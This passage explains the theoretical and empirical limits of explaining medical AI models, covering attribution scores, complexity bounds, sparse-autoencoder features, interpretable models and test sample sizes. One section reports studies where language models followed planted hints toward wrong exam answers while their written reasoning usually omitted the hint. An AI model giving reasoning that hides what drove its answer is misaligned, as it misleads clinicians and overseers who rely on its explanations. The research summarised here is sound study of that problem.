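Sensitivity here is the chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is the chance of recognising a rising one, each measured on the model on which the user's rule does worst. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

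The proof works much like the table. Whatever the model does inside the range, you can bend the curve outside the range to give the model any score. If a user who sees a zero answers "falling" 70% of the time, the user will be right about C 70% of the time and about A 30% of the time. No rule can make those two numbers add up to more than 100%.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the range in question, as a lactate of 1 does here. The family of possible models must also include curves made of straight pieces that bend in the right places. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't. In a linear model, risk rises by the same amount for every unit of lactate, so the score divided by the distance from the baseline is exactly the slope.

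Extra knowledge about a model can also resolve the ambiguity. If the developers had built the lactate model so that risk could never fall as lactate rises, models A, C and D would be impossible, and a score of zero would prove that risk was flat from 1 to 4.

The theorem shows that SHAP scores alone carry no guarantee, not that they are misleading for any particular hospital's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. They prove that for a very simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline.

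They then trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the datasets came from a hospital, and the image tests measured the effect of changing single pixels, which isn't what a radiologist would want to know.

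I don't think these results contradict those of Fan and colleagues, who found that Integrated Gradients beat random selection in all nine tests on hospital records. Fan and colleagues deleted features entirely, which is a large change and fairly close to the comparison with a baseline that completeness is about. Bilodeau and colleagues changed a feature by up to a tenth of its range. A score can be a decent guide to the effect of removing a lactate result from the record but useless for predicting the effect of changing it from 4 to 4.4.

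Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake when it took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. Suppose a trial has two rules, and one raises the hazard ratio by 0.1 when used alone but lowers it by 0.1 when the other is already in force. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, which is zero, yet dropping it from the trial would raise the hazard ratio by 0.1.

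### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the exact question and then running the model enough times to answer it. For the lactate patient, the question might be how the risk changes as lactate rises from 3.5 to 4.5 while everything else in the record stays the same. Testing that range in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs, which would be enough to separate A, B and C. If the developers also know that the risk can't change faster than 0.2 per unit of lactate, then the risk anywhere in the range is within 0.01 of the risk at the nearest tested value.

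That speed limit is important. Without it, the risk could spike between 4.1 and 4.2 and nobody would see it. The theorem behind the recommendation includes the limit as an assumption, and for n runs at randomly chosen values of one feature it gives

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

with a specificity of 1. Here ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, δ is the size of the change in the feature, and L is the speed limit. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each run has a 40% chance of revealing the change, so five runs catch it 92% of the time.

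The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features a question covers. Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000 runs for ten features with the same settings, for example ten pixels where a watermark appears. This is consistent with the chance that a random run reveals the change, which falls from 0.4 for one feature to about 0.4¹⁰, or 1 in 9,500, for ten. By the same arithmetic, 20 features would take about 200 million runs. An X-ray with 50,176 pixels would take far too many unless someone narrowed the question.

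A narrower question can be easy to answer. To make sure their network relied on the "MGH" tag, Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to other films and counted how often the network's answer changed, instead of using a heatmap. This treats all the tag's pixels as one feature that is either present or absent, so it takes two runs per film.

Running the model repeatedly with different inputs still only shows how the model behaves. The predicted risk may fall when someone enters a lower lactate, but that doesn't mean a treatment that lowers lactate would help the patient. Changing lactate while holding blood pressure and acidity fixed may also produce a combination of values that no patient could have.

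### Simpler explanations must be wrong somewhere

Attribution scores are only one kind of explanation. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, considers any simpler function g that approximates the model f, whether it is a decision tree, a list of rules or a smaller network. To define "simpler" without favouring one format, Rao uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function:

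K(g) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x }

U is a computer that can run any program, p is a program and |p| is its length. Changing the programming language changes the complexity K by no more than a fixed amount. CURB-65 has a very low complexity because a program can replace the full 32-row table of its scores by counting the yes answers.

Rao then proves a gap theorem:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

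The constant c depends only on the choice of computer. The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

A network with seven million weights could still have a short and perfect explanation, because K measures the complexity of the function the network computes, not the size of the network. If someone trained a network as large as CheXNet to reproduce CURB-65 exactly, its function would be only as complex as a short program that counts up to five points. Storing seven million weights at 32 bits each takes 224 million bits, which is only an upper limit on the complexity of CheXNet's function. Nobody knows how far below that limit the true complexity lies, and no general method exists for calculating it.

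A short program isn't necessarily easy to understand. A few lines of code can print the digits of pi, but nobody could predict the millionth digit by reading them. Similarly, a model with low complexity can be described briefly, but the description may not be useful to a doctor.

The theorem also does not establish how often the explanation is wrong or by how much. A single wrong answer is enough to satisfy it, and the input could be an image of television static that no hospital would feed to the model. For a model that returns a probability, the error could be the difference between 0.82 and 0.8200001. An explanation that matched CheXNet to three decimal places on every chest X-ray ever taken would still count as a failure under the theorem, even though it would be a great success by any other standard.

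The minimum number of errors in a short explanation depends on how much pattern there is in the model's outputs. Rao considers the extreme case of a function that assigns yes or no at random to every combination of n findings. Rao's counting argument shows that an explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of them. Rao claims the same for explanations almost as long as the table, but the printed proof doesn't support that. With 20 findings there are 1,048,576 possible patients, so the supported result covers explanations shorter than about 189,000 bits, or 24,000 characters of plain text. But the outputs of a useful clinical model follow patterns in disease, and nobody has measured how compressible those patterns are.

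Rao also argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The gap theorem alone doesn't prove this, because it rules out only an error of exactly zero, and a nonzero error can still be negligible.

### One label or a whole report

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the quality of the model into the calculation. They argue that four things can't all be true together: the task is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is short enough for people to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. By *completely faithful* they mean that a fixed program could read the explanation and calculate the model's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Their inequality is

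E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e_X| + 2 log(L|e_X| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

The first term measures performance. Q(Y|X) is the probability the model assigns to the correct output Y for input X, and 1/Q is called the perplexity. A model that assigns the correct output a probability of 0.82 scores −log₂ 0.82 = 0.29 bits, and one that assigns it a probability of 1 scores 0. The second term is the length of the explanation in bits, plus a small logarithmic correction, where |e_X| is the number of characters and L is the number of bits per character. On the right, C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. E is the average over cases, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the patient.

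Someone with a complete explanation of a model knows the probability it assigns to every possible output. A short code is then enough to identify the correct output, and the better the model, the shorter the code. Together, the explanation and the code are a recipe for producing the correct output, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such recipe.

If the output is a single label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", a program that prints "pneumonia" has the same length for every film. C(Y|X) therefore never exceeds a small constant. The right-hand side of the inequality stays the same regardless of the network's size or the difficulty of the diagnosis, so the inequality doesn't imply that an explanation must be long.

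The inequality also sets no meaningful limit on explaining CheXNet, because it concerns an explanation of the model's output probabilities for one input. For a film that CheXNet scores at 0.82, the statement "pneumonia 0.82, no pneumonia 0.18", written to the computer's full precision, is a completely faithful explanation by this definition, but it is useless to a radiologist who wants to know why the model gave that score. Suzuki and Wang extend their result to the whole model by noting that a global explanation must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, give or take a constant. For a yes-or-no label, that minimum is tiny, so the theorem doesn't prove that CheXNet has no short global explanation, although that may still be true.

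A system that writes reports is different, because its outputs can be long and varied. A 300-word report has about 1,700 characters, or roughly 13,000 bits, and C(Y|X) could be in the thousands. The inequality can then require a real trade-off between a better model and a shorter explanation. But it never requires an explanation much longer than the report, since a program can always store the text and print it. A person would read 300 words in about 76 seconds at 238 words a minute, the reading speed Suzuki and Wang use when they discuss human limits.

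The constant c weakens the result further because it is negative and includes three times the length of the program that interprets the explanation. A radiologist who reads "consolidation in the left lower lobe" draws on years of training, and a program that could do the same would be very long. If the explanation is for a reader like that, c could easily cancel out the few thousand bits on the other side.

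Poor predictability can also account for complexity that the explanation leaves out. If a model can't predict exactly how a radiologist will word a report, the performance term is large and may cover most of the complexity. In reply, Suzuki and Wang prove that this isn't true in general, using a source that always produces the same long, patternless string. A perfect model of that source has no uncertainty, so its explanation has to contain the string. The example is valid, but radiology reports are nothing like the output of such a source.

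Suzuki and Wang make a stronger case when they calculate how long it would take to read a model's weights. A person reading day and night could read about 4 billion bits a year. A network with a billion weights in a common 16-bit format has 16 billion bits, which would take about four years, while CheXNet's 224 million bits would take about three weeks. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This advice is sensible, but their theorem doesn't justify it for a model that outputs one label. They leave the limits on partly faithful explanations, the kind hospitals get, to future work.

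### The cost of exact answers

Even when a short and faithful explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the features are independent, computing exact SHAP scores is about as hard as computing the model's average output. This computation is quick for decision trees, but for logistic regression, which doctors have used for decades, it belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast method.

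Much of that difficulty comes from the choice of scale. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the features and then converts it to a probability. For the sum, unlike the probability, each feature's SHAP score is just its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. Switching to the sum does not simplify a neural network's scores in this way, because the complicated part of its calculation comes before the final conversion.

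Another kind of exact explanation is a *sufficient reason*, a set of findings that settles the answer whatever the other findings are. If a patient with pneumonia is confused, has high urea and is breathing fast, those three facts guarantee a CURB-65 score of at least 3. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such reasons are to find in different models. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a single weighted sum with a threshold. For a neural network with several layers, there is no known fast method even for checking a proposed reason, and finding the smallest one is harder still. This difficulty is closely related to that of verifying networks. Finding the smallest reason is also hard for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret.

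These are worst-case results about exact answers. They don't rule out finding a sufficient reason for one patient, or estimating SHAP scores by sampling. But an estimate has some error, and the user has to know how large it is.

### Narrow questions

Many questions about a model can still be answered definitely despite the proofs. Suppose a hospital's software raises an alert when the predicted risk reaches 0.30, and the laboratory's lactate measurements can be off by 0.3 either way. A doctor might ask whether measurement error alone could have hidden an alert for the patient with a lactate of 4. Under model A, the risk is 0.155 at 3.7 and 0.245 at 4.3. Seven runs at steps of 0.1 show that the risk stays below 0.30 throughout this range, because it can change by at most 0.2 per unit of lactate. Measurement error alone therefore could not have hidden an alert, and this answer is completely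 faithful to the model.

The answer for one patient doesn't apply to the next, who may have the same lactate and much lower blood pressure. It also doesn't explain why the risk starts to climb above a lactate of 3. Each of those questions needs its own runs of the model. Somebody has to think of each question first, which is a serious weakness when the model's fault is a shortcut that nobody suspects.

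## Can researchers look inside the network, or build one that needs no explaining?

Researchers can put medical names to some of what a network has learned, and for one prostate cancer system they have shown that the output depends on the named parts. They are still far from naming everything. Models that need no explaining exist for tables of findings, such as age and blood pressure, and these are often as accurate as black-box models. Building such models for scans and free text is much harder.

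Looking inside a network, or building one that needs no explaining, can help researchers notice faults that nobody thought to test for. They rarely find such faults by running a finished model and checking only its outputs.

### Probes and concept vectors

A network turns an image into a series of long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations alone. To find out whether a chest X-ray network registers pacemakers, a researcher records its activations on films with and without a pacemaker, then trains a weighted sum of them to tell the two groups apart. If the sum also distinguishes the two groups on new films, the activations contain information about pacemakers.

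The network may still ignore it. A network could register every pacemaker and never use that fact when it scores pneumonia. A *concept vector* gets closer to what the network uses. The probe's weights define a direction v among the activations, and the researcher measures how the disease score S changes when the activations a move slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v

If the gradient is (1, 0.5) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. TCAV, the method that helped people reject faulty dog-breed classifiers, reports the share of images with a positive sensitivity. But like gradient heatmaps, it only describes the effects of tiny changes, and someone must first think of the concept and collect examples of it.

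### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone naming them in advance. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero. The hope is that each entry will stand for one thing, because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use this version on images of prostate tissue:

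h = ReLU(W_e(z − b_d) + b_e)

ẑ = W_d h + b_d

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here z is the list of 768 activations for one patch of tissue. The encoder (W_e and b_e) turns it into h, a list of 3,840 *features*, none below zero. The decoder (W_d and b_d) computes an approximation of z from h. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second part is λ times the sum of the features, so every active feature adds to the loss.

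Suppose the activations are (3, 4), and the decoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly with 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, for a total of 7, or with 5 of the third alone, for a total of 5. The penalty is lower with the third feature, so a combination that turns up often tends to get its own feature.

*SCALE* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to turn 1,536 activations from cancer slides into 12,288 features. Other versions replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features.

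The training loss includes no medical concepts, so someone has to work out what each feature means after training. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate the feature most and writes a label. To test the label, they use it to predict which new inputs will activate the feature. The causal test is to set the feature to zero, run the rest of the network and see whether the output changes as the label implies. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets a similar standard for explanations of vision models, which people should be able to understand, check by experiment and use to change the model's behaviour precisely.

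### Features in radiology models

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to MAIRA-2, which writes draft reports on chest X-rays. They extracted 16,384 features from its middle layer, had GPT-4o label them, and scored how well each label predicted when its feature would be active. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

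The good labels described something specific, such as the placement or removal of chest tubes. But GPT-4o received only text, so it may have missed features that respond to something in the image.

Bouzid and colleagues then boosted one feature at a time while MAIRA-2 wrote its reports, and used a language model to judge what had changed. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and no other. About 35% did not change at all. When they boosted a feature labelled as reporting urgent findings by telephone, one report that had ruled out a collapsed lung described a small collapse instead. The labels may be wrong, the features may mix several concepts, or boosting a feature at every word may be too crude. Whatever the cause, a label that predicts when a feature is active is not enough to predict how the feature affects the report.

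Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, worked with 909,873 CT and MRI images and measured how well sparse autoencoder features could identify anatomy in a scan. The full activations of BiomedParse, a network trained on medical images, gave an AUC of 0.907. Ten features kept 87.8% of that, or about 0.80.

This figure overstates how much performance the ten features kept, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is 55% of 0.907. The ten features kept about 73% of the advantage over guessing. For DINOv3, a general-purpose network, the same calculation lowers the reported 82.4% to 61%.

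As a control, they also applied the autoencoder to a network with random weights. It reconstructed the activations well, explaining up to 91.5% of their variation, but the resulting features identified anatomy poorly, with AUCs of 0.606 to 0.651. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful.

A vision-language model labelled the 100 most focused features from each network. A separate run of the same model then picked the right label out of five for 70 of the BiomedParse features and 83 of the DINOv3 features. Guessing would get about 20 right for each network. No clinician checked the labels, the scans showed normal anatomy, and Wesp and colleagues did not switch any features off.

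### Switching features off in a prostate cancer model

The best causal evidence comes from prostate biopsies. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, from pattern 3 to pattern 5, the most aggressive. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activations of a pathology network. They used pathologists' outlines to name 69 of the features after structures such as sieve-like cribriform glands.

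MAIRA-2 generated its reports without the autoencoder, which researchers used only to measure what was happening inside the model. Zafeiriou and colleagues made an autoencoder part of their system. Their grading network receives only the autoencoder's 2,048 features, so any information the autoencoder loses can't affect the grade.

Researchers set the named features for each pattern to zero and counted how many areas the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they also set 20 random sets of unnamed features to zero. Each random set had the same number of features as the named set, and its features were active about as often.

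| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas given that pattern | Change with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap, because removing the information changed the network's answers. The random sets are an imperfect control because they matched the named sets on how often the features were active, but their features could have been active more weakly. Still, that seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for pattern 3.

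As a side effect, removing the features for well-formed glands made the network assign 52% more areas to pattern 4. It seems to treat the absence of low-grade evidence as a sign of a higher grade, which pathologists using the system would want to know.

Switching off a feature shows that the network needs it, but the feature's name could still be wrong. Only one of the five features named after comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour gland) responded to it more than to anything else. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points can also learn different features. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming seven times, including on three autoencoders trained separately. The accuracy of the maps barely changed for five of the six structures, but the AUC for comedonecrosis ranged from 0.719 to 0.860.

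Switching features off can also remove shortcuts. Witte and colleagues took pairs of images of the same prostate samples, prepared for the computer in two ways, and trained a probe to tell them apart. They deleted the features the probe relied on most and trained a model to predict relapse from the rest. Its predictions carried over better to images prepared in other ways. Because they retrained the model after deleting the features, this doesn't show what an existing model had relied on.

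They knew about that shortcut in advance, but a labelled list of features can also reveal one that nobody suspected. Witte and colleagues describe ProtoMIL, a slide classifier whose developers had experts look through the features, pick out those that responded to ink and staining marks, and switch them off. With a probe, the experts would have had to think of ink beforehand.

### The trade-off between faithful, readable and complete

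Features explain only part of how a network works. A *circuit* also includes the connections through which some features produce others. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in a photo-recognition network that responds to cars, and its weights show that windows at the top and wheels at the bottom activate it. Researchers can test a circuit by copying activations from one run of the network into another and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Medical examples are still rare, but Zafeiriou and colleagues cite one that used this method to study why deliberately altered slides can fool pathology models.

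Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) turn this into a test in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. A model passes if someone can give a checkable account of every part and of every way the parts combine. For example, if one part calculates a risk from age and another calculates a risk from blood pressure, the account must also cover whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. They call the test sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails might still be explainable.

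The prostate system hasn't passed it. Most of its 2,048 features have no name, and nobody has described how five neural networks combine them.

Such an explanation is hard to make faithful, readable and complete at once. An account of MAIRA-2 that used all 16,384 features would cover a lot of what the middle layer contains, but most of the labels would be unreliable. Limiting it to the 288 well-labelled features would make it readable but leave out most of the model. Vague labels don't help either. Seventeen features got the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which is easy to read but was useless for predicting when they would be active.

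Wesp and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they chose between 32 versions of their autoencoder. For DINOv3, the version with the most focused features ranked only 11th for performance. In the prostate system, about half of the areas assigned to pattern 4 were still assigned to it after all the named features for that pattern were removed. These experiments give some idea of how much a simpler explanation leaves out, while Rao's theorem guarantees only that it is wrong somewhere.

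### A language model's written reasoning

A medical language model can write out its reasoning, but that text may omit things that affected its answer. The same network generates both the reasoning and the answer, one word at a time, and nothing forces the reasoning to be complete.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from medical licensing exams. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted a phrase from the question for each reason. The researchers then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they took as a sign that many of the stated reasons did not drive the answer.

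But exam questions usually contain several clues. One describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and large vacuoles full of microbes in his white blood cells. A doctor would probably give the same diagnosis without the words "silver hair", even though the silver hair was a genuine reason for it.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that blanking out a phrase was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and blanking out phrases lowered its average accuracy by two percentage points.

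Their other experiment is more convincing. They added a hint that a wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still chose the wrong option 80% of the time. A doctor reading the explanations would usually have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

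Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated this on a larger scale. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions, either made-up clinical evidence for a wrong option or just a claim that the option was right. For 1,153 of the questions, they checked whether the models mentioned the sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong option: false evidence | Chose the wrong option: bare assertion | Response didn't mention the evidence | Response didn't mention the assertion |
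|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often, and the models mentioned it less. R1-14B and OSS-120B also show the longer reasoning they write before responding, which left out the misleading sentence only 2% to 19% of the time. GPT-5.4's developer hides that text. Even these figures may overstate how open the reasoning is, because a model can mention the sentence without stating that it affected the answer.

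Linzmayer and Elhadad also took 40 cases in which R1-14B chose the wrong option and its reasoning never mentioned the misleading sentence. They cut the reasoning off at different points, added the first part to the question with the misleading sentence removed, and let the model finish. When the misleading sentence gave false evidence, the model typically had at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong option once it was given about the first third of the reasoning. When the sentence was a bare assertion, the model needed nearly the first three-quarters, although a model may settle on its answer late in any case.

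The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer but left out where the idea came from. Blanking out a phrase can't detect that kind of unfaithfulness, because it tests only the reasons the model wrote down.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each fact in a question changes a model's answer with how much the model's explanation implies it does. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a wide interval of 0.18 to 0.77. That model is long out of date, so the score is most useful as an example of how to measure whether an explanation is partly faithful.

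### The asthma rule

A model that is interpretable by design doesn't need any of these tests, because the explanation is the model. For tables of patient data, the main example is the *generalised additive model*:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the risk, β₀ is a starting level, and each f is a curve that shows how one finding raises or lowers the score. The curves can have any shape, so the model can learn that risk is flat until age 65 and then climbs. A doctor can print each curve and read it. Some versions also include terms for pairs of findings, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a doctor can read as a coloured grid.

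The ward patient from the Shapley example shows why pair terms can matter. The risk was 10% with neither finding, 20% with fast breathing, 30% with low blood pressure and 60% with both. If the model only added the two effects on this scale, the risk with both would be 49%. A pair term of 0.44 would raise it to 60%. The doctor could see that term, which the Shapley scores didn't show.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But another team working on the same data had trained a program that produced readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowers the risk of death.

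The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma often went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their death rate.

The neural network had presumably learned the same thing. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they decided not to use the network on patients because it might contain similar mistakes that nobody had found. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, and the asthma effect appeared again, this time as a graph. A doctor can delete the asthma term. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be riskier, since the model might learn the same pattern from something related, such as an inhaler prescription.

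Testing on held-back patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the rule, because the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care. The rule would have improved the model's score. Someone still had to look at the rule and recognize that it was dangerous. If the misleading factor had been less familiar than asthma, a doctor could have read the graph and seen nothing wrong.

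Additive models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built another one to predict hospital readmissions from nearly 4,000 features. Each feature's graph is readable, but no doctor will read all of them. Merry and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, a large regression may not be explainable, while a small enough neural network could be.

### Concepts and prototypes for images

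Additive models don't work on raw images because they need inputs that a person can interpret. The same pixel could show rib in one patient's X-ray and lung in the next, so a curve for its brightness would mean nothing.

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that doctors have chosen, then calculates its answer from those alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) built one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If the model misses a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that concept and see the new grade. Training the model requires concept labels on thousands of X-rays, which are expensive to produce.

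These models can also use information that has nothing to do with the concepts. The concept scores are usually probabilities, and small differences between them can carry this information. Suppose the model gives "bone spur" a score of 0.71 on films from one clinic and 0.73 on films from another. A radiologist would read both as "probably yes", but the final step could use the difference to identify which clinic the patient attended.

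This is called *leakage*. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a model could make useful predictions through concepts that should have contained no information about the task. Forcing every concept to be a yes or no leaves much less room for leakage, but also discards legitimate uncertainty about whether a concept is present.

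Zafeiriou and colleagues let the grading network use unnamed features as well as named ones, rather than claim that a bottleneck restricts it to the named ones. They then measure how much the network relies on the named features.

A *prototype model* compares parts of an image with examples from its training data. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen and colleagues (2019) calculate the similarity as

s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

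where d is the distance between the activations of the two image parts and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The model's score for each diagnosis is a weighted sum of the similarities. Barnett and colleagues (2021) built a version for breast masses on mammograms and used radiologists' marks during training to keep the comparisons on relevant tissue.

The sum is easy to follow, but the similarity comes from a deep network. A radiologist who sees two matching patches can't tell whether the network matched them on shape, brightness or something people can't see. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that noise too faint for people to notice, or ordinary image compression, could change which parts the model rated as similar. Prototype models illustrate why Jacovi and Goldberg want people to check claims that a model is interpretable by design.

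### Should hospitals avoid black boxes?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should not rely on a black box when a readable model does equally well. A post-hoc explanation can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which one. Afroogh and colleagues make much the same point when they define their terms, saying that a model with a completely faithful explanation would no longer be a black box.

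Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. For most problems, many models fit the data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. A readable model also makes it easier for a doctor to account for something that isn't in the data, because the doctor can see what the score already includes.

The evidence mostly supports the idea that readable models can be as accurate as black-box models on tabular data. In the pneumonia study, the additive model with pair terms had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a black-box method that averages many decision trees. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

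The usual reply is that scans and clinical notes don't come with readable features, so Rudin's argument applies only once somebody has built those features. The results for images are mixed. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model did slightly better than an ordinary network on knee X-rays but worse on photographs of birds, where its error rate was about 20%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

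Zafeiriou and colleagues compared two grading networks of the same design, one using the sparse features and the other the original activations. On biopsies from the hospital that supplied the training data, the sparse version's output overlapped slightly less with the reference markings, scoring 0.728 compared with 0.742 on a scale from 0 to 1. On biopsies from another hospital, it scored higher, with 0.658 compared with 0.623 for pattern 4 and 0.507 compared with 0.439 for pattern 5. In this case, using features that people could partly name reduced accuracy very little and may have made the model more robust. But the autoencoder derives those features from activations that a large pathology network computes from the pixels, and that network is as much of a black box as CheXNet.

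## Can a complex model be tested on every input?

Nobody can test a chest X-ray network on every image it could receive. But testers can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate, because that limit depends on how many cases they check and how they choose them, not on how many inputs are possible. Testing becomes impractical when they have to show that the failure rate is extremely low, or that the limit holds for a small group of patients.

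### Counting the inputs

Each X-ray that CheXNet analyzes has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel can have any of 256 shades of grey, there are 256^50,176 possible images, or about 10^120,836. A computer checking a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27 of them.

Patient records can be much simpler. A model that takes 40 yes-or-no findings has 2^40 possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer could run them all in under two weeks at a million a second, but nobody knows the right answers to compare with the model's. There are more than 130 possible inputs for every person alive, so most have never matched a patient with a known outcome. Testers of a CURB-65 program don't have this problem, because the published rule gives the correct score for all 32 sets of answers.

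Testers can still run every profile to answer questions that don't require knowing the correct answer for each one. For example, they could compare every pair of profiles that differ only in low blood pressure to see whether having it ever lowers the predicted risk.

Most possible images look like television static, and no hospital will ever produce them, because neighbouring pixels in a real X-ray usually have similar shades. Testers can skip those images, but they can't list the ones a hospital could produce. They would need an exact rule for which grids of pixels are chest X-rays, covering every body, posture, exposure, machine and implant.

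The list would also be far too long. If each of the 50,176 pixels in one ordinary film could either stay the same or shift by one shade, there would be 2^50,176 possible films, or about 10^15,104, and a radiologist couldn't tell them apart.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the patients it will meet, and testers pick n of those patients at random. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, a formula that Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply to aircraft computers. The chance of no failures is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still believable after a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

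(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how high a failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. If a model has no failures in 300 patients, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 patients with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. The CheXNet paper compared its network with radiologists on 420 images, so even a perfect score would only have shown a failure rate below about 0.7%.

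The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula. The 30,000 patients are enough whether the model accepts a trillion inputs or 10^120,836.

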